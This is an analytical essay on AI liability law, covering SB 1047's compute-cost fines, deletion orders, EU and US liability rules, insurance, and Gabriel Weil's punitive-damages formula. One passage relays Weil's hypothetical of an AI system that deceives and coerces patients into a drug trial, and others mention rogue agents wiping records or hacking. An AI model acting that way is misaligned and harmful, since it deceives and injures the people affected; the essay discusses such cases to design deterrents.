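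r × N × w / (3600 × f × u)

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when California debated the bill, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million, so the maximum fine is about $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one.

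Nvidia's newer B200 chip is a little more than twice as fast in the same format, and faster still in an 8-bit format that some developers use for much of their training. The table assumes that the B200 rents for $4 an hour and also runs at 40% of its top speed.

| | H100, 16-bit | B200, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second achieved | 4 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^15 |
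| Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | 69 million | 31 million | 15 million |
| Price per hour | $2 | $4 | $4 |
| Compute cost | $139 million | $123 million | $62 million |
| Maximum for a first violation (10%) | $14 million | $12 million | None, because SB 1047 would not cover the model |
| Maximum for a later violation (30%) | $42 million | $37 million | None |

SB 1047 counted operations regardless of number format. The 8-bit run has as many operations as the others but costs less than $100 million, so the bill would not have applied to it. Estimates in 2024 also fell on both sides of $100 million. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes rough arithmetic by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips.

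These maximums are too small to deter the developer in the example from skipping the safety programme. It would save $50 million and pay $14 million, a gain of $36 million even if the authorities were certain to catch it. For the fine to reach the required $250 million, the run would have to cost $2.5 billion at the 10% rate or about $833 million at 30%.

The harm requirement weakens the incentive further. If skipping the programme doesn't count as an imminent threat, the developer pays only after an accident. With a 5% chance of an accident and a 40% chance that the victims can trace it to the developer, the expected fine is about $280,000.

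The maximum fine also did not depend on the size of the harm. For the $139 million model, it would have been $14 million whether a violation injured one person or did $2 billion of damage. A court could have imposed a smaller fine for the injury, but it could have gone above $14 million for the larger harm only by awarding damages.

### What this base reaches

Compute cost works best as a base for fines in the cases that turnover handles worst. If the laboratory with €10 million in turnover spent its €2 billion on a single model, a maximum fine of 10% of compute cost would be €200 million, compared with €15 million under the EU AI Act. The ten-person start-up would owe nothing under SB 1047 unless it had trained or fine-tuned a very expensive model of its own.

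The base is also the same whether the developer sells the model, gives it away or keeps it for internal use. SB 1047's pre-release safety duties would have applied to any use of a model beyond training and evaluation, so they would have covered a trading firm that ran a frontier model only on its own computers. Turnover might understate what that firm gains from the model, but the fine could still be based on the cost of the training run.

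A developer also knows its compute cost before it decides how much to spend on safety. It can calculate its maximum fine on the day training ends, without waiting for sales figures, guessing how much damage an accident would do, or wondering whether a court will include its parent company's revenue.

Moving the business to another company does not lower the compute cost used to calculate the fine, because that cost is tied to the model. But the fined company could still be left without money to pay. SB 1047 therefore directed courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would otherwise prevent the state from collecting.

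Compute cost is a poor guide to how much money a developer has left, because it measures what the developer has already spent. A laboratory that used its last €2 billion on a training run may be unable to pay a €200 million fine.

### How much spending the base leaves out

The final training run is a small part of the cost of producing a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The company said this excluded its earlier research and experiments. If SB 1047's 10% rate had applied to V3, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $560,000.

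Large American developers also spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Most of that went to experiments and other work that did not end up in a released model. If final training runs accounted for a fifth of the total, a 10% fine based on their cost would be at most $100 million, compared with $500 million if it were based on all research and development computing.

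The final version of New York's bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), limits compute cost to "the final training run". By then, this definition affected only which developers the bill covered, but in a penalty clause it would have excluded most research spending from the fine.

The federal FRONTIER Act uses a much broader measure, "AI-related development expenditures", but only as a coverage threshold. If it were the penalty base, a developer could not reduce its fine by shifting spending from the final run to experiments. A developer that reaches the bill's top tier by spending $10 billion over 36 months spends about $3.3 billion a year, and a fine of 3% of that annual spending would be $100 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine that large for a first violation only if the model had cost $1 billion to train.

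But a broad measure brings back the bookkeeping problem that California tried to solve. Authorities would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a new data centre counts as AI development. Developers would have more reason to dispute those decisions if the figure set the fine, because every dollar excluded would lower it, whereas a coverage threshold only matters to developers close to it.

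A legislature could choose a base in between, such as the market price of all the computing power a developer uses for research. Developers already record which jobs run on their chips because they have to divide the chips among teams. Authorities would still have to separate the computing power used for research from that used to serve customers, but they could leave out salaries, data and buildings.

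### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes $139 million of computing today would take about $17 million in two years, even if chips did not get cheaper. The maximum fine for a first violation would drop from $14 million to $1.7 million, although the later model could do just as much damage.

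SB 1047 would have stopped covering the model well before then. If the price of an H100 fell from $2 an hour to $1.40, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $97 million, just under the $100 million threshold. From 2027, California's regulators could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen with inflation. In 2024 Zvi was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. The RAISE Act had the same two-part test, and a reader of Zvi's later post on it pointed out that this loophole would become easier to exploit as hardware got cheaper.

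The fine for frontier models may still grow, because developers tend to spend the savings on bigger runs. On the B200 figures above, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.2 billion, making the maximum fine $123 million. A commenter on *SB 1047 Is Weakened* used similar reasoning to defend the dollar threshold, arguing that if more spending produces more capable models, the first dangerous ones will probably be expensive, and governments will have some time to respond before cheaper ones catch up.

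That is a reasonable defence of a coverage threshold, which only has to catch the first dangerous models. It doesn't work as well for a penalty, because a developer that releases a dangerous model two years after the leaders can do the same harm, and there may be many more such developers. A legislature could correct for this by raising the percentage over time or by setting a minimum fine that doesn't depend on cost.

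### Ways to make the base smaller

A developer could lower its fine by splitting its work into several training runs. If it trained one general model for $270 million, it would face a maximum fine of $27 million under SB 1047. If it trained three specialised models for $90 million each instead, it would face no fine. New York's original bill added up the costs of a developer's frontier models but counted only those that cost more than $100 million, so it would not have covered the three models either. Splitting is only worthwhile if the specialised models do the job nearly as well as the general one.

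Moving work to a later stage of training can be more attractive. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, cost about $294,000 in computing. This made the model much more capable and would have added at most $29,400 to a fine of 10% of compute cost. Developers can also have a model use more computing power on each answer, which improves the results but adds nothing to the base because it happens after training.

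A legislature can count later training in the base. According to Morrison Foerster, the amended RAISE Act's 10^26 threshold already includes computing used after the original training run. Counting the computing power used to generate answers would be harder to justify, because the base would then grow with the number of customers and start to resemble revenue.

The maximum fine is ambiguous when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. SB 1047 made a company responsible for a model that it had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Suppose a company spends $20 million to fine-tune a model that somebody else trained for $200 million. The maximum for a first violation would be $2 million if "the computing power used to train the covered model" meant only the fine-tuning, and $22 million if it included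 the original training.

Distillation lets a developer train a model on the outputs of a stronger one and get some of the benefit of an expensive training run without paying for it. SB 1047 would have covered a distilled model only if it was expensive enough to qualify on its own. The original RAISE bill counted every model distilled from a frontier model, whatever it cost. A commenter on Zvi's post said this could mean that a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on its own specialised models might become a regulated developer because an intern spent a few hundred dollars distilling a large public model.

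New York's final text covered distilled models only if their compute cost exceeded $5 million. If it had kept the fine of up to 5% of compute cost, the maximum for a model just over that threshold would have been about $250,000. Yet the distilled model could be nearly as dangerous as the stronger model it was derived from, which may have cost a thousand times as much to train.

A developer that owns its chips may spend less per hour than the cloud price. If an H100 costs $30,000 and lasts four years, and electricity and other running costs add $0.40 an hour, the developer's own cost is about $1.26 an hour. The 10^26 run would then cost $87 million, compared with $139 million at the cloud price of $2 an hour. SB 1047's market pricing would have prevented developers from claiming the lower figure and treated owners and renters of chips the same.

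But the average market price can be disputed. Cloud companies charge more per hour on demand than under a three-year contract. If those prices were $4 and $2, the base could be $278 million or $139 million. New York's first amendment specified "published" market prices, which would probably have favoured the higher figure because large customers negotiate discounts in private. Some developers also design chips that nobody else can rent, so a court would have to price those by comparison with something similar.

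SB 1047 let the developer make the first estimate of compute cost when determining whether a model was covered, as long as the estimate was reasonable. The penalty clause did not specify whose estimate to use for the fine, so a court would presumably have decided after hearing from both sides. This improves on New York's original bill, which based the fine on the cost the developer reported.

### Whether the fine discourages research and safety work

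The coalition is right in a narrow sense that the fine penalises research, because each extra dollar spent on training raises the base by a dollar. If a developer expects a 20% chance of a fine, that dollar adds one cent to its expected fine at New York's original 5% rate and two cents at SB 1047's 10%. A developer that complies with the law avoids this cost, apart from any risk of being fined by mistake. One or two cents on the dollar seems unlikely to deter much research, since the price of computing changes by far more than that from year to year.

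Safety training also uses computing power, so a developer that spends less on it can face a lower maximum fine. Suppose the $50 million safety programme consisted entirely of extra training to make the model refuse dangerous requests, on top of a $139 million run. A developer that ran the programme and then broke some other rule would face a maximum fine of $18.9 million. If it skipped the programme, the maximum for the same violation would be $13.9 million.

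Excluding safety training from the base would keep it from raising the fine, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their training as safety work. The same round of training often makes a model both safer and more useful. A simpler answer is to leave the base alone and let the court reduce the fine for a developer that did serious safety work. Safety testing is less of a problem, because testing a finished model is not training and would not raise the base.

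### Fines on project costs in China

Chinese law has long used a project's cost to set fines in construction. Since 2016, its Environmental Impact Assessment Law has set a fine of 1% to 5% of a project's total investment for companies that start building without an approved assessment. The fine applies even if the project hasn't polluted anything yet, though officials consider any harm when they choose the percentage.

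Before 2016, the law set the fine at between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, regardless of the project's size. Officials first told the company to apply for approval retroactively, and could fine it only if it failed to do so. For a project worth 1 billion yuan, the maximum fine was 0.02% of the investment, so a company in a hurry had little reason to wait for approval. The new range for the same project is 10 million to 50 million yuan.

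The amendment also stopped companies from avoiding a fine by applying late, and the central government began a campaign of environmental inspections at about the same time. Any improvement in companies' behaviour is therefore hard to credit to the new base alone. Officials also face a time limit, because the environment ministry advised in 2018 that they could not fine a company for building without approval if they discovered the violation more than two years after construction ended.

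The 1% minimum is worth copying. SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill set only maximum fines, so a court could have imposed a token fine on the developer of a model that cost $1 billion. A 1% minimum would have guaranteed a fine of at least $10 million. But costs are easier to verify in construction than in AI training. An official can see a half-built factory and compare its declared cost with that of similar factories, while outsiders can observe little of a training run.

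Under China's planning law, a company that builds without a planning permit can owe a fine of 5% to 10% of the construction cost if it can correct the problem. If it can't, officials can order it to demolish the building, and it loses everything it spent.

### Deleting the model

The April version of SB 1047 would have let a court order a developer to delete a model and its weights in response to harm or an imminent threat. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has already obtained such orders against companies that misused personal data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures.

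An order to delete a model works like a fine that grows with the cost of training, and nobody has to calculate the base. Let V be the profit the model would still have earned, R the cost of training a replacement, and L the profit lost while the developer does so. The developer can either replace the model or give up on it, so deletion costs it the smaller of:

V and R + L

Suppose replacing the model costs $139 million and takes 90 days, and the model earns $2 million in profit a day. Deletion then costs the developer $319 million, as long as the model would otherwise have earned at least that much. With a detection probability of 0.2, the developer's expected loss is about $64 million, more than the $50 million it saves by skipping the safety programme. The 10% fine on the same model has an expected cost of less than $3 million.

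Deletion deters less as a model ages. Better algorithms make a replacement cheaper, and a model that the developer planned to retire next month has little profit left to lose. Deletion is also all or nothing. If a court can order it for a late report as well as for a skipped safety programme, the threat of deletion gives developers no extra reason to avoid the more serious violation. The April text partly avoided this problem by reserving deletion for cases of harm or imminent danger.

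Copies are a bigger problem because deletion, like a ban, does little once the developer has published the weights. The developer may also have used the model to train a smaller one with many of the same abilities, which it could keep unless the order covered it. The order against Everalbum covered any model built with the misused photos, and an order against an AI developer would similarly have to cover any model distilled from the deleted one.

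The European Commission can order a developer to take a model off the market under the AI Act, which is a milder penalty than deletion. The developer in the example loses $2 million of profit a day but keeps the weights, so it can fix the model and release it again. A laboratory that uses its model only for its own research would lose nothing from a market withdrawal, but it would lose the whole training run if it had to delete the model.

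## Harm caused: damages, and why they may not be paid

Damages under tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them, grow with the harm, unlike the fines in SB 1047. They don't depend on a new AI statute, and they go to the victims instead of the state. But a developer pays them only if somebody is hurt, sues and wins, and only up to what it owns.

### How courts set damages

A court that awards compensation tries to put the victim where they would have been without the injury. It adds up medical bills, lost income and property damage, and usually includes an amount for pain and suffering. If the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, American courts can add punitive damages.

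Most claims rest on negligence, so the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care, under which a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A developer that skipped the $50 million safety programme would fail this test, because the programme would have prevented $100 million of expected harm.

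Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which carry large risks for others even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category.

Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. In principle this is strict liability too, but the victim has to prove a defect. For design defects, many American states require proof that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, which is close to requiring proof that the maker was careless.

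If victims always win and collect, strict liability makes the developer's expected damages equal to the expected harm. The developer then weighs other people's losses as if they were its own, and regulators don't need to know how much its precautions cost.

Under negligence, a developer that has met the standard of care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, just as a developer that follows a rule owes no fine for them. Courts can also judge only the precautions they know about, and a victim's lawyer may never learn of a test the developer could have run.

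### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software now counts as a product. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) cites a recital that treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

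Some countries will miss the deadline. Five days before it, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. A developer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update while it controls the software.

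Under the directive, victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage, and countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. The old rules allowed a cap of €70 million or more.

The directive still leaves large gaps, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. If a model shut down a hospital's computers, injured patients could claim under the directive, but the hospital couldn't. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

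A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, since developers sometimes find out what a model can do only after releasing it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered some of the gaps by helping victims who sue for negligence under national law. If a company had broken a duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

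The 2026 incidents with AI agents revived the idea of AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left. Later that month, the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagreed over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

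### American cases and bills

American courts have only begun to decide whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The court let her product liability claim proceed, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim and no higher court reviewed the ruling. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 on similar grounds.

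In both cases, nobody doubts which model talked to the victim. Blame is harder to assign when an autonomous agent causes an accident, and the problem is more pressing because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same article, Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law".

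Members of Congress have offered several remedies:

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Would the victim have to prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | No, if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous |
| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers | Yes, as a breach of a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
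| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | For developers, yes, as a failure to set reasonable limits on hacking |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers of agents | No |

Members of Congress have made four AI liability proposals, none of which has become law. Senators Durbin and Hawley sponsored the first (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the second. The third, by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, includes both criminal and civil liability (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The fourth, Rep. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat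 rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed. Unlike the European directive, it counts financial and reputational injury as harm. A victim could win by proving negligent design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. If the defect were proved, the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care". A system that broke an applicable safety rule would count as defective, but compliance would not be a complete defence. If the developer were insolvent, the company that deployed the system might have to pay instead.

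### Proving who caused the harm

Courts have few precedents on who should pay for harm caused by a rogue AI agent, partly because the developer and the user both shape its behaviour (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). If a bank's agent wipes a supplier's records, the cause could be the model's training, the bank's instructions, or a malicious command from other software.

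Suppose the victims of the $2 billion accident have a 0.5 chance of proving that the developer was responsible, rather than the 0.4 in the earlier example. The safety programme then reduces expected damages by 5% × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $50 million, which equals its cost, so the developer has just enough reason to run it. By the earlier formula, damages would have to be $4 billion for the developer to take the whole harm into account, but compensation is limited to $2 billion.

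Any further reduction in the damages the developer expects to pay changes its decision. If the court assigns 40% of the blame to the user, the programme saves the developer only $30 million in expected damages, so the developer skips it. Sharing the blame gives the user a reason to be careful, but that doesn't help if only the developer could have prevented the accident.

Damages are even harder to recover when the harm comes from a crime. If somebody uses a model to write malware, the developer can argue that the deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. That argument may fail if the risk of such misuse is what made the developer's conduct careless. But the attacker may have used several models and deleted the records, so nobody can tell which one supplied the dangerous part.

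California's Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in 1980, when women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, sued but couldn't identify which manufacturer had made the pills. The court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share, which was reasonable because the pills were all alike. But AI models differ in safety, so dividing damages by market share would charge a careful developer for accidents that its rivals' models caused.

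### Harm that nobody sues over

If a model's error costs 100 million people $5 each, the total harm is $500 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. A class action can combine the claims, unless the developer's terms of service require each user to pursue their claim individually in private arbitration.

Copyright law avoids this problem by setting minimum damages per work, regardless of how much the owner lost. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated books. Without those minimums, the authors might have had to prove how many sales each had lost.

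Other victims suffer large losses that the law doesn't compensate. American courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. If an attack carried out with a model's help closed a port for a week, the port could claim for its damaged equipment, but factories waiting for parts would probably get nothing. If the port's damage were $200 million and the factories lost $1.8 billion, the developer could owe compensation for only a tenth of the harm. People in other countries may have no court with power over the developer, and people not yet born can't sue.

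### Damages larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that if a company might cause more harm than it can pay for, it acts as if the harm were no larger than its assets. It takes too little care and engages in dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

The table shows how much two rounds of safety work, each costing $50 million, would reduce expected damages for developers with different assets. The attribution probability is 0.5, and the developer is strictly liable for the $2 billion accident.

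| Developer's assets | Saving from the programme (5 points of risk) | Saving from the second round (3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $1 billion | $25 million | $15 million |
| $2 billion | $50 million | $30 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $30 million |

A developer with $1 billion in assets skips the programme, because skipping it saves $50 million and adds only $25 million to its expected damages. Its assets have to reach $2 billion before it complies. Wealth beyond that doesn't change its decisions, and even the richest developer skips the second round.

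Negligence can work when the developer has fewer assets, as Shavell also showed. The chance of an accident is 10% without the programme and 5% with it. If a court accepts the programme as reasonable care, a developer that runs it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Running the programme therefore saves 10% × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50 million, so assets of $1 billion are just enough. But victims would have to prove carelessness as well as causation, and if that cut their chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.25, the saving would fall back to $25 million.

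For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $2 billion is about two weeks' sales. The judgment-proof problem affects such a company only in larger disasters. If it has $100 billion in assets, it loses the same $100 billion whether an accident does $500 billion of damage or $5 trillion, so it has no financial reason to keep the damage to the lower figure. If an accident killed everyone, there would be no claimants or courts, so the developer would pay nothing.

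The state may also weaken the threat of damages by rescuing the company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "charity hazard" and asks whether the frontier AI industry is becoming too big to fail. Japan holds nuclear operators liable without limit, but after the 2011 Fukushima disaster the government lent the plant's owner, TEPCO, enough money to stay in business and compensate victims.

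### Evidence from oil, factories and hospitals

Texas offers a good test of the theory. In the early 2000s, the state began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, which work like insurance for the cost of plugging wells and cleaning up sites. Before then, a small producer could abandon its wells, go bankrupt and leave the state to pay. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) compared producers before and after the requirement applied to them.

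Roughly 5% of producers left the market immediately, most of them small companies with poor environmental records. The smaller producers that stayed cut production by about 4%, and environmental outcomes improved. Large producers, which could already pay for their own damage, changed little. These results fit Shavell's model, including its prediction that companies able to escape liability do too much of a dangerous activity.

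Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a change in the opposite direction in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In 1998 the US Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* decision made it harder, in parts of the country, to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries' plants rose by 5% to 9% compared with other plants. Production didn't explain the increase, but the companies had invested less in reducing pollution.

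Both studies concern familiar kinds of pollution that inspectors can find and trace to a site. They show that companies respond to liability when somebody is likely to enforce it. Enforcement is less certain for AI accidents.

The evidence from medicine is mixed on whether the threat of damages prevents harm. Several American states have capped damages for patients' pain and suffering, so hospitals there have less to lose from a mistake. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 and found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually rose compared with other states. But in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found no decline in the quality of care after caps.

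Some of the precautions that liability encourages may also be wasteful. Active-duty members of the American armed forces can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5% without measurably harming patients. Doctors are a poor comparison for AI developers, though, because insurance pays most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium often depends more on speciality and location than on past mistakes.

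### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and proposes collecting them earlier, as punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk too large to insure or compensate. Developers would owe these damages even if they had not been malicious or reckless. Weil would support this with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities (Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*).

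In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces patients into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the case shows that the developer released a system it wrongly believed to be safe. A system with broader goals might have done something much worse.

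The punitive damages for one plaintiff would be:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm that the developer could expect to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure over all compensable harm.

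Suppose N is $900 million and a model is sure to cause two compensable injuries. In the first, deceived patients lose $10 million, and precautions against the deception would reduce the catastrophic risk in full proportion, so E is 1. In the second, a customer loses $20 million through an ordinary billing error, and E is 0.25. The average E, weighted by damages, is 0.5.

| Case | Compensation | Share of compensable harm | E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub> | Punitive damages |
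|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived patients | $10 million | 1/3 | 2 | $600 million |
| Billing error | $20 million | 2/3 | 0.5 | $300 million |

The two awards add up to N, so the developer pays for the whole catastrophic risk although the catastrophe never happened. Punitive damages in the patients' case are twice those in the other case, although the compensation is half as large. A developer that fixed only its billing software would avoid the $20 million, but the full $900 million would then be awarded in the patients' case. It could reduce that sum only by making the catastrophe less likely.

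Weil defines C<sub>T</sub> as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, which can make punitive damages too low. Suppose the only revealing case has a 10% chance of happening and would cost victims $20 million. Expected harm is $2 million, so the formula gives punitive damages of ten times N and the developer expects to pay N. If a jury used the actual $20 million as C<sub>T</sub>, it would award only N, and the developer would expect to pay a tenth of what it should.

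Damages can also be too large for the developer to pay. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion. Without insurance, a developer with $1 billion in assets could ignore nearly all of that expected harm.

### Objections to the proposal

The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be valid. In the example, the patients' award is 60 times their compensation and the customer's is 15 times. A limit of nine times would allow $270 million in total, less than a third of N. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Nearly all of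 N would fall on such people.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that Weil's proposal would therefore require a major change throughout tort law. Precedent leaves some room for the proposal. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil would apply punitive damages even to developers that had not. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current law greatly restricts punitive damages, so the proposal probably needs legislation and a court willing to uphold it.

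A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more, and N would differ by as much. Weil suggests building an estimate from tests of what a model is able and inclined to do, which would give a lower bound. Jurors would then choose a figure within the range that a reasonable developer should have reached. Critics call this speculative. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that any policy on AI risk relies on some such estimate. That is true, but a legislature can require a safety test without choosing between a risk of one in a thousand and one in a million, while the size of Weil's award depends directly on that choice.

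*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that enough revealing cases are unlikely to occur, and that rare awards by different juries would be a noisy guide for developers. Developers might also learn to prevent the small, revealing accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this second problem, and says it is why the formula has to give so much weight to E<sub>P</sub>. But a jury would have to estimate E<sub>P</sub> too, and nobody has data on how precautions against deceiving patients affect the chance of extinction.

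### Compulsory insurance

If a developer can't pay for the damage it might do, the law can require it to buy insurance. Suppose the developer with $1 billion in assets has to insure against the full $2 billion. An insurer that checks whether the safety programme is in place would charge about $50 million less when it is, which gives the developer the same incentive as one with $2 billion in assets. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same premium either way. The developer then saves $50 million by skipping the programme and no longer risks even its own $1 billion.

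The effect of insurance therefore depends on what insurers can find out. Trout lists cases in which they enforced safety codes, audited companies and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information. For frontier AI, Trout favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. The requirement would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up only to cover itself, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though it did not fund the research.

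Nuclear power is the closest precedent, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons from it for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large American reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide what to do about any damages above it.

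Because reactor owners share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to watch the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their safety. Insurers paid about $71 million over that accident, well within the limits. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ten times the American limit. If a disaster that size happened in the United States, victims and taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

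A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI developers partly liable for each other's catastrophic failures, so each would gain from giving its safety methods to rivals. But careful developers would also pay part of the damages for a careless developer's accidents, so the scheme works best if they can inspect that developer or exclude it.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the risks that private companies won't, and charge each developer according to its risk. Setting the charges would require the same uncertain estimates as Weil's formula, but a single agency could revise them every year. Developers would pay before any accident, and would know which changes would lower their charges.

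### Ways to avoid paying

Akey and Appel's factories show why a developer might put a risky agent business into a separate subsidiary. If the subsidiary had $20 million in assets and victims could sue only that company, the safety programme would reduce expected damages by $500,000. In practice, victims could also sue the developer for its own carelessness in training the model, but courts rarely make a parent pay merely because it owns the subsidiary.

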